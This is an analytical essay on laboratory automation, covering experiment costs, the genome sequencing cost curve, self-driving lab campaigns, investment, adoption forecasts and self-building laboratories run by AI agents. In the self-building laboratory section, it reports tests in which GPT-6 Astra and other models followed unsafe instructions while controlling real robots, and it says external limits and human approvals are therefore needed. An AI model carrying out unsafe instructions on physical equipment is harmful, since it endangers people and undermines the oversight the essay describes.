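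The percentages imply that overhead would fall by a factor of about 170. Suppose an experiment costs $100 today, of which $5 is for reagents. For reagents to make up 90 percent of the cost, the overhead would have to fall from $95 to about 56 cents. The experiment would then be 18 times cheaper, which is more than Kelly claims.

The improvements he describes are large, but not that large. He told Sequoia Capital that instruments at an ordinary bench are in use less than 20 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent in a robotic laboratory. On a later call with investors, Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) added that its robotic laboratory fits the same equipment into a third of the space and runs 168 hours a week instead of 40. Together, these changes would reduce the space needed per experiment by a factor of about 12. If all overhead fell by that factor, the $100 experiment would cost about $13,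 and reagents would make up 39 percent of it. That would still be a big saving, but overhead also includes management and safety compliance, and those costs do not fall in proportion to floor area.

A laboratory can also keep paying for space it no longer needs. Ginkgo, which had cut back its operations, spent $54 million in 2025 on premises it leased but did not occupy, according to Ginkgo Bioworks' *DNA Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026). On the same call, Kelly said that more than 95 percent of pharmaceutical research budgets go to the laboratory bench. This share compares manual benches with automated equipment and is separate from his estimate of overhead. He based the 95 percent figure on a dinner with a couple of heads of research, who had put the share at 99 percent.

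Scientific American reports that Ginkgo opened its cloud laboratory to outside scientists in March 2026, at prices starting from $39 per run. That price may be more or less than what the run costs Ginkgo. In the second quarter of 2026, the company lost $57 million on revenue of $20 million. The loss has many causes, but a company in this position may well be selling some runs below cost to attract customers.

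The start-up Lila Sciences claims a greater saving than Ginkgo. It says it used its AI system to develop an experimental cancer treatment, which engineers immune cells inside the patient's body, for roughly 1 percent of what the leading rival programme cost. Scientific American calls this a company case study, not an independently established benchmark. The percentage could change a lot depending on whether Lila counted the cost of its robots and of training its AI model. A later developer can also avoid dead ends that an earlier one paid to explore. Lila's figure is therefore weak evidence of how much automation itself saves.

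### Equipment for $5,000 and for $47 million

Self-driving laboratories can be cheap to build. Gaulin reports in *How Self-Driving Labs Can Cut Automation Costs by 90 Percent* that a team led by Timothy Noël at the University of Amsterdam reduced the price of one from about $50,000 to $5,000. The team 3D-printed many of the parts and designed the lab so that it can run without its own instrument for analysing the products. A printed device collects the samples, and a chemist carries them to an instrument that several groups share.

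The team used the system to improve several types of organic reaction. But chemists have to carry the samples, and the time this takes offsets some of the saving. The system can run continuously if it has its own analyser, which costs extra. It also has trouble with solids, chemicals that react with air, and extremely harsh conditions. *A User's Guide to Your First Self-Driving Liquid Handling Lab* (2025) also describes the cost of instruments as a barrier, and offers free building plans for cheap robots that handle liquids.

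The Innovative Genomics Institute in California has a mid-priced system, costing $1 million, that isolates microbes from the guts of cattle. Scientific American reports that one automation engineer and one microbiologist run it. Assuming that each of them costs the institute $150,000 a year and that the system lasts five years, labour is still the larger expense, at $300,000 a year compared with $200,000 for the equipment.

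An automated system planned for Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory in Washington State, is at the high end of the cost range. Ginkgo Bioworks (2025) announced a four-year contract, worth up to $47 million, to design and build the system, which will be used to study microbes. Ginkgo told shareholders that it will have 97 robotic carts and more than 100 instruments by 2030. That is up to about $485,000 per cart, including design and installation. PNNL plans to house the system in a new 32,000-square-foot facility. Some reports confuse it with the $4.66 million prototype that the US energy secretary inaugurated in December 2025.

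An expensive system can still be cheap per experiment. If the $47 million installation ran a million experiments a year for five years, the equipment would cost $9.40 per experiment. At 100,000 a year, it would cost $94. The Amsterdam system's equipment cost falls to $10 per reaction after only 500 reactions. A large installation therefore makes sense only if enough scientists have work for it.

### How reading a genome became cheap

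The best long-term record of an experiment becoming cheap comes from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which has tracked what its sequencing centres spend to read DNA. The table's figures come from Wetterstrand and LoTempio's *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*.

| Date | Cost of one human genome | Change since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95,263,072 | |
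| October 2007 | $7,147,571 | 13 times cheaper in six years |
| October 2009 | $70,333 | 102 times cheaper in two years |
| October 2011 | $7,743 | 9 times cheaper in two years |
| January 2015 | $3,970 | 2 times cheaper in three years |
| October 2015 | $1,245 | 3 times cheaper in nine months |
| May 2022 | $562 | 2 times cheaper in six and a half years |

The cost of sequencing a genome fell by a factor of about 170,000. If it had only halved every two years, in line with the trend in computer chips, a genome would have cost about $74,000 in 2022. The official series ends that year. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, which republishes it, gives the present cost as around $500.

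The fastest fall in cost began when the centres changed their method. Until late 2007, they used Sanger sequencing, which reads DNA fragments in thin glass tubes. The figures from January 2008 onward reflect new machines that read huge numbers of fragments at once. The new method saved far more than gradual improvements to the old one had. Automating an existing protocol step by step may never cut costs this much, because it leaves the basic method unchanged.

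The new machines read shorter fragments, which are harder to piece together, so the centres had to read each part of the genome about 30 times instead of 6. The cost of reading a million letters of DNA fell by a factor of almost 900,000, from $5,292 to 0.6 cents, but a usable genome needed five times as many letters.

Prices then levelled off, apart from a sudden drop in 2015 when a more powerful machine arrived. They seem to have been approaching a minimum set by the cost of materials and equipment, but we can't confirm this from the totals alone. Weaker competition may also have contributed. One manufacturer, Illumina, had come to dominate, and NHGRI stopped tracking two rival technologies at the beginning of 2013.

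Reading a human genome has become cheap, but the official cost of $562 does not cover finding out why a patient is ill. It includes staff, chemicals, administration and a share of the price of the machines. It excludes quality control, the development of new technology and most of the data analysis, such as finding the differences between one person's genome and another's and working out what they mean. Since 2008 the calculation has also relied on a reference genome being available to guide the analysis.

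### Lowering the materials floor

Using less material is the most direct way to lower the minimum cost of a run. At $1,283 per litre, a reaction of 2 millilitres costs $2.57 and one of 20 microlitres costs less than 3 cents. Robots help because they can dispense smaller amounts accurately. According to Kelly, Ginkgo's sound-driven dispenser handles billionths of a litre, while a person with a pipette is accurate only down to about a millionth. Using plates with more wells also saves plastic. Recursion's plates have four times as many wells as the ones in Ginkgo's protein campaign.

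But dispensing errors are proportionally larger in small volumes. An error of 50 nanolitres is 0.25 percent of a 20-microlitre reaction and 5 percent of a 1-microlitre one. More repeats can average out random errors, but they use up some of the material saved.

Small containers can also change the result. Ginkgo's cheapest recipe did well only in tubes. Smith and colleagues think this is largely because liquid in the small wells has less surface area relative to its volume and so takes in less oxygen. Retesting the best mixtures in larger containers uses up some of the saving. Some experiments, such as testing how a finished aircraft part breaks, cannot be made much smaller.

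Simulation saves materials by replacing some experiments, but a model is only as good as the measurements behind it. Brad Ringeisen, who directs the Innovative Genomics Institute, told Scientific American that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, worked because it had a large, carefully curated dataset to learn from. Its predictions are cheap for a new user partly because other scientists had already paid for the experiments. Ginkgo Bioworks argues that better simulations of cells will likewise require more laboratory data. Ginkgo earns money by producing such data, but the argument is plausible for any subject in which few measurements exist. Where good data are available, simulation can greatly reduce the number of experiments, though each remaining one costs as much as before.

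### Why cheaper experiments can raise total spending

Total spending is the cost per experiment times the number of experiments, so it rises if the number grows faster than the cost falls. Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 tests a year at $100 each and spends $100,000. If the cost falls to $10 per test, the laboratory spends $50,000 to run 5,000 tests and $300,000 to run 30,000. Spending is most likely to rise when the lower cost makes new uses worthwhile, such as testing every chemical in a large collection instead of a few promising ones.

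Kelly expects this to happen in biology. On the call with investors, Ginkgo Bioworks showed a 1952 IBM advertisement for a calculator that could do the work of 150 engineers. Kelly said that automation made computing so useful that demand for it, and the number of engineering jobs, grew enormously. The comparison shows that a market can grow this way, but not that the market for experiments will. Ginkgo also has a commercial interest in the comparison, because it wants to sell more laboratories.

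Genome sequencing gives mixed evidence on whether cheaper experiments raise total spending. Wetterstrand and LoTempio describe how lower costs led NHGRI to sequence more species, then to study parts of the human genome linked to disease, and later to read whole human genomes in large numbers. Yet NHGRI's budget for its sequencing centres fell from $199 million in 2002 to $60 million in 2020. At the official costs, the 2002 budget would have paid for about three human genomes and the 2020 budget for roughly 80,000. Hospitals, companies and other funders may have spent more over the same period, so worldwide spending could still have risen. But when experiments get cheaper, a public agency with a fixed budget runs more of them without spending more.

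Making some experiments cheaper can also increase spending on work that remains expensive. Suppose a company spends $100,000 to screen 10,000 chemicals at $10 each, then $1 million on follow-up studies of the 20 that deserve one, at $50,000 each. If the price of screening falls to $1 per chemical and the company screens 100,000, its screening bill stays the same. But at the same success rate it finds 200 candidates, and studying them all would cost $10 million. It could instead study only the 20 most promising of the 200, and probably get better candidates for the same total as before.

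## How fast automated experimentation has grown

Machines that make experiments cheaper change science only when laboratories adopt them. There are good records of how many experiments individual machines have run and a few records of how many laboratories use such machines, but none of the share of all experiments that machines carry out.

### Campaigns since 2009

The table lists systems by the year their builders reported them. The autonomy levels come from Tobias and Wahab, and a dash means they gave none. Published accounts rarely include the hours people worked, so the last column lists people's main tasks instead.

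| Year | System | Experiments | What counts as one | Level | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Adam | Up to 1,000 started per day | A growth test of yeast, usually four days long | 4 | Built the biological model, supplied strains, removed waste |
| 2016 | ARES | More than 600 | Growing carbon nanotubes under one set of conditions | – | Set the target growth rate |
| 2019 | Towing tank, MIT | About 100,000 in a year | Pulling a structure through water once | – | Built the tank, chose the goals |
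| 2020 | Mobile robot, Liverpool | 688 in 8 days | Testing one catalyst mixture | 3 | Chose the ten variables |
| 2022 | Cell-culture robot | 143 in 111 days | One way of growing retinal cells | – | Chose the settings to vary |
| 2023 | A-Lab | 353 in 17 days | Baking and scanning one powder | 4 | Chose the targets, dealt with faults |
| 2026 | Ginkgo with GPT-5 | Over 36,000 in six months | One protein mixture | – | Wrote protocols, prepared and loaded materials, retested the best mixtures |
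| 2026 | La Agente Óptima | 8 planned for one night | One reaction with a valid yield measurement | – | Set the number, started the run |
| 2026 | Self-building laboratory, Toronto | 96 in one 8-hour run | One well of quantum dots | – | Set the goal, approved the plans |

The 33-foot towing tank at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) measures how structures vibrate as they move through water. Engineers need to know this for the pipes that connect undersea oil wells to the surface. After some initial runs, software chooses the settings for the next ones. According to MIT News' *Intelligent Towing Tank propels human-robot-computer research*, the tank works without interruption or supervision.

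The Liverpool robot searched for a better catalyst for producing hydrogen using light. Brown, Soni and colleagues (2026) report in *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* that the best mixtures were six times as active as the ones it started with.

Some recent campaigns are much smaller. In *La Agente Óptima* (2026), an operator asked a software agent for eight more measurements of a reaction's yield, and the agent monitored the search overnight. In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had software work out how robots could make quantum dots, which are tiny glowing crystals. The experiment used only 96 wells, but the achievement was that software prepared the laboratory.

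The range of automated experiments has grown, but the number run per day has not risen steadily. Adam could start 1,000 a day in 2009, while the Liverpool robot averaged 86 in 2020 and A-Lab about 21 in 2023. Brown and colleagues explain that automation came later to materials science than to biology and chemistry, partly because robots struggle with solids, powders and thick slurries. Since 2016, self-driving laboratories have made carbon nanotubes, solar cells, battery liquids, ceramic powders and electronic polymers.

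The autonomy grades have not risen much either. Adam was already at level 4 in 2009, and in July 2025 Tobias and Wahab knew of no system at level 5. Progress has also stalled at times. Research on self-driving laboratories declined sharply in the 1990s, when interest in AI fell. In Times Higher Education's *Robot era nears as machine conducts 100,000 experiments a year* (2019), King recalled that nothing happened for a few years after Adam, "but now everything is happening".

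### Which comparisons are fair

Recursion's robots can test 2.2 million wells a week, or about 314,000 a day, while the cell-culture robot tested 1.3 conditions a day. The number of experiments depends heavily on how small and quick each one is, so this 240,000-fold difference does not measure how much more science Recursion does. Each of its wells shares a plate with 1,535 others, whereas the cell-culture robot had to keep mammalian cells alive and free of contamination for long periods.

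In *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery*, Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026) consider the information gained from each experiment and how efficiently a laboratory turns data into knowledge, as well as the number of experiments per unit of time. If a new machine runs 100 times as many experiments in the same time, but each provides a fiftieth as much information, the laboratory gains information only twice as fast as before.

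It is fairer to compare a machine with people doing the same experiment. Brown's group built a robot called Ada and later adapted it to make and test electrodes, which it did three times as fast as people. Brown and colleagues also report that ARES was up to 100 times as fast as conventional methods, and Scientific American gives a similar figure for A-Lab compared with a human researcher. The gain varies a lot between kinds of experiment, and some of it comes from the machines working at night.

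The MIT team compared its tank with a doctoral student, who would complete at most 1,000 such experiments in five years. The tank does 100,000 a year, which is 500 times the student's rate. But a student also takes courses, analyses data and writes papers, so the ratio doesn't show how much faster the tank does each experiment. The team's figures are also not quite consistent. In a passage of its paper quoted by Times Higher Education, the team wrote that the tank does a student's entire experimental work every two weeks, which would be only 26,000 experiments a year.

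A laboratory's output during a short campaign can be higher than its normal output. A-Lab tried 353 recipes in a 17-day campaign, or about 21 a day. Its fault statistics cover 2,455 samples over 18 months, or between four and five a day. A fair comparison between laboratories would use periods of similar length and include time lost to repairs, upgrades and waiting for new work.

Better software can also reduce the number of experiments a laboratory needs to run, so a simple count can make an improvement look like a fall in output. Dixia Fan, who led the towing tank project, calculated that testing every combination of ten values for each of eight variables would require 100 million experiments, which would take about 1,000 years even at the tank's pace. The software chose which experiments to run and reduced the number to a few thousand.

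### How many laboratories use them

No one appears to have measured how much of all scientific experimentation is automated, whether by steps, working hours, experiments or kinds of experiment. The closest thing to an estimate is Jason Kelly's informal figure for manual lab work, which covers only spending in the drug industry.

Lists of self-driving laboratories show that they are spreading, but not how fast. The Acceleration Consortium, a research network based at the University of Toronto, keeps a public worldwide list, but it includes a hub that develops software and robots for other laboratories, so its length would overstate the number of working systems. Brown and colleagues list ten laboratories from materials science, five of which first appeared in 2020, but these are chosen examples and do not show that growth peaked that year. In April 2025, *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on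 the potential for artificial intelligence across chemistry* described the laboratories under development as too numerous to name. New ones keep appearing, such as the one Attwood (2026) describes in *Nottingham develops self-driving laboratory for advanced materials discovery*.

A count of laboratories would not give the automation share, because it would leave out how much work each laboratory does and how much people do elsewhere. In an extreme example, MIT News reports that the towing tank had already run a number of experiments comparable to all earlier ones worldwide on the same type of vibration. That single machine brought the automated share of all experiments ever done in its small field to roughly half, although the share of laboratories with such a machine must have remained small.

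Automation has probably reached only a small share of the kinds of experiment that scientists do. Lee and colleagues describe the first generation of self-driving laboratories as limited to narrow fields. According to Tobias and Wahab, most experiments in these laboratories search for the best settings of a process. Such searches are less common in biology, which has relatively few self-driving laboratories even though companies have long sold robots for biological work.

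The share by working hours is harder to guess, but the laboratories still need many people. The Acceleration Consortium has seven self-driving laboratories led by more than 35 staff scientists, according to its *AC Labs and Facilities*. That is an average of more than five per laboratory, not counting the researchers who use the laboratories. Even AI systems that do research entirely on computers usually allow people to take part. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of 24 systems for automating research, found that 21 had at least one point where a person could step in.

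Building the machines also takes time. The Canadian government funded Ada in June 2018, and the team reported its first results in 2020. Brown and colleagues expect later projects to go faster, because adapting an existing flexible system is easier than building a new one.

Cloud laboratories could spread automation without requiring every group to build its own robots. Emerald Cloud Lab, one of the largest, says a customer making full use of a subscription can process 46,620 samples a year, about five times the 8,880 possible in a traditional laboratory. These figures describe capacity, not actual use. A rival, Strateos, has ended public access and now builds private systems for customers. Tobias and Wahab found few published cases in which AI directed experiments in a cloud laboratory.

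Scientific American reported that Ginkgo's new service was receiving "a handful" of inquiries a day in mid-2026. Five a day would be about 1,800 a year, and not every inquiry leads to an experiment. In *Self-driving labs = infrastructure, not just intelligence*, Evans and Desai (2026) question whether outside demand is large enough to support an open platform on which many customers share laboratories. They point out that almost every company needs computers, but far fewer need experiments. Their doubt is more persuasive because they work in venture capital and are otherwise enthusiastic about the technology.

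### Money promised and results delivered

Investors and governments expect much more automation than there is today. The table shows some of their commitments.

| Programme or company | Amount | Type of commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission, US government | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Awards for AI in science, only partly for automated laboratories |
| AI Scientist programme, UK | £6 million | Funding for 12 projects |
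| Acceleration Consortium, Canada | 200 million Canadian dollars | Government research grant |
| Periodic Labs | $300 million | First round of private investment |
| Lila Sciences | $235 million | Private investment |
| Eli Lilly and Nvidia | Up to $1 billion | Joint investment over five years |

The British programme belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which doubled its original budget. The funding averages £500,000 per project. Evans and Desai report that another government body, the Sovereign AI Unit, also invited proposals for autonomous laboratories in late 2025. The table omits this call for proposals because it is not yet an investment.

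The largest figure in the table is the maximum spending under a plan by Lilly, a drug company, and Nvidia, which makes AI chips. They announced the plan in January 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, a technology vendor. It would come to $200 million a year if they spent the full amount. The money is meant to connect Lilly's robotic laboratories with computer models, so not all of it will pay for experiments.

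These sums are large for a young field but not for drug research. A Deloitte study cited by IntuitionLabs put the average cost of developing a new drug at $2.23 billion for the 20 largest companies in 2024. Periodic Labs and Lila together raised less than a quarter of that.

Results so far are modest. Roche said in March 2026 that AI had helped it develop a possible cancer drug 25 percent faster. Recursion has moved several drug candidates into clinical trials, and Insilico Medicine, which also has a robotic laboratory, has permission to test ten candidates in people. Reaching a trial shows that a candidate is promising enough to test, but not that it works or that robots made it cheaper to develop. Matt Gardner, a biotechnology specialist at the property firm CBRE, told Scientific American that the industry hopes for faster and cheaper drug discovery but is "not there yet".

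It is too early to judge most of these investments, because much of the money was invested less than two years ago and drugs usually take many years to reach patients. Funding can buy robots quickly, but the automation share will rise only if scientists keep using them.

### Forecasts

In August 2024, Axios' *Self-driving labs are the new AI asset* reported that self-driving laboratories could make the development of new materials 100 to 1,000 times as fast. A material currently takes an average of 20 years to go from discovery to mass production, so a hundredfold gain would reduce this to about ten weeks. The Acceleration Consortium's *what is an sdl?* gives a lower forecast of as little as one year, a twentyfold gain, with costs falling from $100 million to $1 million. Both forecasts far exceed the median sixfold saving in experiments that Adesiji and colleagues found. Much of the 20 years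 also goes into scaling up production, which a faster search for materials would not shorten.

The Nobel Turing Challenge aims to build AI systems by 2050 that can make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. King wrote in 2026 that progress is ahead of schedule, but this is hard to check because the milestones in his article, such as recovering from failed experiments, have no dates. He has become more optimistic since 2019, when he told Times Higher Education that robots were unlikely to replace scientists in the foreseeable future. He still writes that no system matches the breadth of a first-rate human scientist.

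Even if the challenge succeeds early, most experiments may remain manual, because a highly capable AI system could make a prizewinning discovery with only a few experiments. Robots could also run millions of routine tests without discovering anything important. Andrew Beam, Lila's chief technology officer, similarly told Scientific American that most Nobel-level discoveries are limited by intelligence, not by the number of experiments.

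In mid-2026, Kelly said that Ginkgo's laboratory was roughly where Waymo's driverless taxis had been five years earlier. If laboratories advanced at the same pace as the taxis, they would reach Waymo's 2026 position in 2031. But, as Beal and Rogers noted, laboratories vary more than roads do, which weakens the comparison. Tobias and Wahab, who unlike Kelly do not sell the technology, still think that customers will eventually be able to subscribe to self-driving laboratories and that only the timing is uncertain.

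Other researchers expect machines to help scientists without replacing them. Brad Ringeisen of the Innovative Genomics Institute calls automation "an assist". Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, was sceptical of the MIT team's suggestion that its tank might be a paradigm shift in research. He told Times Higher Education that such papers usually turn out to be solid work and that only future generations can judge whether a shift has occurred.

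### Why early growth does not reveal the ceiling

Even precise figures on past growth would not settle which of these forecasts is right. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach a limit. A common formula for the share s after t years is

s(t) = K / (1 + (K/s₀ − 1)e^(−rt))

where K is the ceiling, s₀ is the share at the start and r is the early growth rate. The table compares two imaginary futures in which machines start with 2 percent of the work. In one, the ceiling is 60 percent and r is 0.25. In the other, the ceiling is 95 percent and r is 0.24.

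| Years | Ceiling of 60% | Ceiling of 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 6.4% | 6.3% |
| 10 | 17.7% | 18.2% |
| 15 | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| 20 | 50.2% | 68.7% |
| 30 | 59.1% | 91.8% |

For the first 13 years, the two shares differ by at most three percentage points, and a survey of laboratories could easily be wrong by that much. When the share is small compared with the ceiling K, the formula gives almost the same result as s₀e^(rt), which does not contain K. Researchers can therefore estimate the growth rate from early data but can learn very little about the ceiling. The curves separate clearly only after growth toward the lower ceiling begins to slow, when machines do about 30 percent of the work.

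Real data would be harder to interpret than this example because growth has been uneven. Someone who fitted a smooth curve to interest in self-driving laboratories during the 1990s might have concluded that the technology had no future.

Even a share that has clearly levelled off may rise again if a new method raises the limit. Genome sequencing costs, for example, fell suddenly when new machines arrived, which could not have been predicted from the earlier trend. Something similar could happen in laboratories if software learns to set up robots for new experiments, which Bai and colleagues are trying to achieve. They have not yet tested whether reusing the skills their system learns reduces the engineering work and human help needed for the next experiment.

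## Rare and new kinds of experiment

Software that can set up robots for new experiments would matter a great deal, because scientists do many kinds of experiment only rarely. A biologist may copy genes hundreds of times, as thousands of her colleagues do, and machines can already do this. She may also collect sap from a wounded stem, dissect a beetle's antennae and glue a sensor to a leaf, but do each only a few times in her career. The long tail of laboratory work is made up of very many kinds of experiment, each this rare.

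According to the long-tail argument, laboratories will automate one protocol at a time, starting with those they run on the largest scale, where a machine saves the most and keeps the millionth run consistent with the first. Most other protocols will stay manual until robots can do skilled manual work in general, including plumbing and electrical repairs. The argument concerns the order in which machines take over tasks and does not imply that any task is permanently out of reach. It also suggests that automation may not shorten anyone's working day, because a biologist whose robot copies genes will spend the time saved on work that is still manual, such as studying her beetles.

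The share of experiments that are automated could rise even if no one ever automates the rare ones, because scientists may do fewer of them. Large, uniform datasets are easier to justify to investors and funding agencies than small, unusual studies, so cheap automation could draw money toward large projects and away from rare experiments.

### When a protocol is worth automating

Automating a protocol pays when

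R × s > S

where R is the number of times laboratories will run it, s is the saving per run, and S is the extra cost of setting it up on a robot. In the invented biochemical test used earlier to compare costs, the robot saves about $55 per run and costs $35,000 more to set up, so it pays for itself after about 640 runs.

In another invented example, scientists use 10,000 protocols. They run the most common one 64,000 times before the robots wear out, the second most common half as often, the hundredth a hundredth as often, and so on. Automating any of them saves $55 per run.

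| Extra set-up cost per protocol | Protocols worth automating | Share of experiments | Share of kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $350,000 | 10 | 30% | 0.1% |
| $35,000 | 100 | 53% | 1% |
| $3,500 | 1,000 | 76% | 10% |
| $350 | 10,000 | 100% | 100% |

Each tenfold fall in set-up cost makes ten times as many protocols worth automating and adds about 24 percentage points to the share of experiments automated. The n most common protocols account for a share of experiments proportional to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which grows by about 2.3 whenever n becomes ten times larger. For all 10,000 protocols the sum is 9.8, and 2.3 is 24 percent of that. But each step requires more work than the last. Engineers have to automate 90 more protocols to get from 30 to 53 percent, and 9,000 more to get from 76 to 100 percent.

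The result depends heavily on how steeply use falls with rank. The top 100 protocols would cover only 9 percent of experiments if use fell with the square root of the rank, but more than 99 percent if it fell with the square. Without a census of what laboratories do, it is hard to say which assumption is closest to the truth.

Laboratories can also make rare protocols worth automating by sharing the cost of setting up the automation. A laboratory that needs a protocol 50 times would not spend $35,000 to automate it, but 20 such laboratories would run it 1,000 times between them. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes software for this purpose, called VERID. It describes protocols separately from equipment, so that automation can carry over to laboratories with different robots. Each part of a protocol must pass a simulation before the robots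 carry it out. Each laboratory would still have a smaller set-up cost, because it would have to check a borrowed protocol on its own machines.

### Why new protocols can set a ceiling

With a fixed list of protocols, falling set-up costs would eventually bring the automated share to 100 percent. But scientists keep inventing new ones. Suppose experimental work moves to new protocols at a steady rate of 20 percent a year, and people carry out each new protocol by hand for T years until a robot can do it. Work on protocols older than T years then makes up e^(−0.2T) of the total, and the manual share settles at

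1 − e^(−0.2T)

| Time to automate a new protocol | Share of work that stays manual |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 33% |
| 1 year | 18% |
| 1 month | 1.7% |
| 1 week | 0.4% |

If automating a protocol takes a year, the automated share levels off at 82 percent, even though robots eventually take over every protocol. Buying more robots of the same kind would not raise this limit. It rises only if automating a protocol takes less time or scientists invent new protocols more slowly. If the automation time kept halving, the share would approach 100 percent without ever reaching it. But faster automation might encourage scientists to invent protocols faster. If the rate of invention doubled each time the automation time halved, the limit would stay at 82 percent.

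The model's assumption that robots eventually learn every protocol is optimistic. A laboratory that abandons a protocol after ten runs has no reason to automate it unless set-up is very cheap.

Set-up times vary widely. Preparing each of the robot scientist Eve's drug tests took about one person-month, with the robot already in place, while the materials robot Ada took about two years from funding to first results. Automating a whole new subject is harder. *Virtual Laboratories* (Sevilla-Salcedo, Tiihonen and colleagues, 2025) states that building a robot scientist for any new discipline requires significant automation work, and treats as completely out of scope any field where experiments cannot easily be automated, such as the social sciences.

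### Laboratories that set themselves up

AI agents may be able to do much of this set-up work, which would weaken both the long-tail argument and the argument from new protocols. Bai and colleagues describe a "self-building laboratory" that starts with a scientific goal, photographs of the room and access to the controls of its devices. Its agents, which use OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, first build a digital twin, a computer model of the laboratory. They find an existing 3D model of each device or construct one from manuals and pictures. A camera on the robot arm then helps them correct the positions of the equipment.

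The agents work out the movements by trial and error in the twin. This is often enough for carrying a plate across the room. For gripping and inserting, where a millimetre matters, they practise with the real robot and use force sensors to detect when a plate is stuck. An agent that reasons about every movement is too slow for chemistry, so the system saves successful movements as ordinary programs. The agents take over again only when conditions differ from those the program was written for.

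In the main test, the system made cadmium sulfide quantum dots. It chose 48 combinations of acidity and ingredients, put each into two wells of a 96-well plate, and wrote a 236-command program for a pipetting robot. A robot arm then took the plate through 19 stages, including sealing it, setting it down to change grip and loading it into an optical reader. The reader kept the plate at 60°C for eight hours and measured its glow every hour. The dots formed best in alkaline mixtures with a moderate amount of a stabilizing chemical, which fits what chemists already knew.

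The system also learned to open the spring-loaded drawer of an instrument that separates chemicals. It first tried pulling with magnets, but they detached before the drawer was fully open. The agents then had the robot hook one finger of its gripper behind the front panel. In another test, a robot arm took a new vial holder off a 3D printer and pressed it into a stirring device, with a gap of a quarter of a millimetre on each side.

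A further test used the affordable self-driving laboratory from Timothy Noël's team in Amsterdam. Bai and colleagues withheld its original control software and gave the agents its published description, design files, camera views and basic controls. The agents learned to operate it and searched for better conditions for a light-driven reaction. Seven of the nine runs gave usable results. One run failed during preparation. In the other, the only repeat of the best conditions, the liquid broke up in the tubes, so the best result remains unconfirmed.

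These tests show what the system can do but not how often it succeeds. On their project page, Bai and colleagues describe the quantum-dot run as one complete experiment and give no success rate over repeated attempts. A system that fails half the time would still have an even chance of succeeding in a single attempt. The system coordinated several workstations, with a mobile robot carrying samples between them, only in simulation.

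People also set the goal, approved the plan, prepared the stock solutions by hand and fitted a magnetic attachment to the drawer. For the Amsterdam laboratory, an operator told the agents how deep the needle should go. Some devices failed without reporting an error, so the agents could not tell success from failure. Weighing the evidence from different sensors still required human expertise. Disagreements between agents sometimes continued until a person settled them.

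The approvals would be hard to drop. Bai and colleagues cite tests in which GPT-6 Astra and other models followed unsafe instructions while controlling real robots, and argue that safety therefore has to come from limits outside the model. Their robot has a speed limit and stops if it meets unexpected resistance. But a program that checks for collisions will not prevent a robot from mixing two chemicals that should never be mixed. King's survey also points out that a simulation cannot reveal phenomena missing from its model. Someone therefore has to review each new kind of experiment, which adds to the set-up cost even if the agents' own work is free.

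The long-tail argument fails if this human help takes less time than doing the experiment once by hand. Suppose a rare experiment takes a person 20 hours by hand. If preparing the robots takes five hours of human work, automation saves time on the first run. If it takes 50 hours, automation saves time only from the third run onward, even if the runs need no help. Preparation is most likely to be quick for experiments like the quantum-dot test, which used standard plates and instruments that software could already control. Work with living animals, fragile tissue or old instruments without a computer connection would probably take much longer to set up.

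### Robots that can do general laboratory work

A robot that could use ordinary equipment as people do would need far less preparation for each experiment. Today's robots are not close to this. Ren, Liu and colleagues write in *LabVLA* (2026) that people still do almost all work such as picking up a beaker, pressing a heater's button and watching for a colour change. Robot models learn mostly from recordings of household and tabletop tasks, which rarely include pipettes, centrifuges or transparent liquids. Recording laboratory work is expensive because it requires special instruments, expert supervision and strict safety procedures.

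Ren and colleagues therefore generated training data in 10,000 simulated laboratory scenes. Their model turns written instructions and camera images into robot movements. It had the highest average success rate of the models they compared, but these tests were also simulated. Such tests also cover few tasks. *Pipette* (2026) introduces one and compares it with two others, and the three contain 12, 16 and 30 tasks. A model could do well on all of them and still be unable to carry out most of the protocols in a single biology department.

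General AI models are doing better outside the laboratory. *RoboLab* (2026) introduced a set of 120 simulated tasks for a robot arm in an office-like setting. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (November 2026) reported that a control system using Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 82.8 percent of the time on these tasks, compared with 51.0 percent for the best model trained specifically to control robots. Most of the remaining failures appear to come from flaws in the test. But when another team connected Opus 5.5 to the robot differently, it succeeded only 25.3 percent of the time on 30 of the tasks, so the software connecting the model to the robot matters a great deal.

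Results on other tests are lower. In *From Reasoning to Action* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, without special training, completed 44 percent of its attempts at LIBERO-10, a set of simulated robot tasks, and Gemini 4 Argon completed 43 percent. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) reports a success rate of 45 percent on 30 tasks divided among four types of robot.

Even a success rate of 82.8 percent is too low for most protocols. A protocol with ten such tasks in a row would succeed only about 15 percent of the time, unless the robot noticed its failures and tried again. Laboratory tasks may also be harder than the ones in these tests, because some mistakes, such as spilling a reagent, can't be undone. Still, an AI model that was not built for robotics now outperforms the specialists on one test by more than 30 percentage points. If such models become considerably more reliable with pipettes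 than they are now with office objects, much of the long tail of rare experiments could quickly become automatable.

### Whether machines can invent instruments

Experiments with new instruments are especially hard to automate, because at first there are no protocols, robot programs or training data for them. Yet the physicist Freeman Dyson attributed about twenty scientific revolutions in the past five hundred years to new tools, compared with seven to new concepts. Such counts are subjective, but an automated laboratory is limited to the experiments its equipment can run and the effects its sensors can detect. King calls the invention of new instruments the most advanced form of experimental design and thinks AI scientists will eventually have to design and commission their own.

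To invent an instrument, someone has to notice that existing ones cannot make a certain measurement, find a physical effect that could make it possible, design and build the device, and check that its readings are correct. AI agents have recently done parts of this work.

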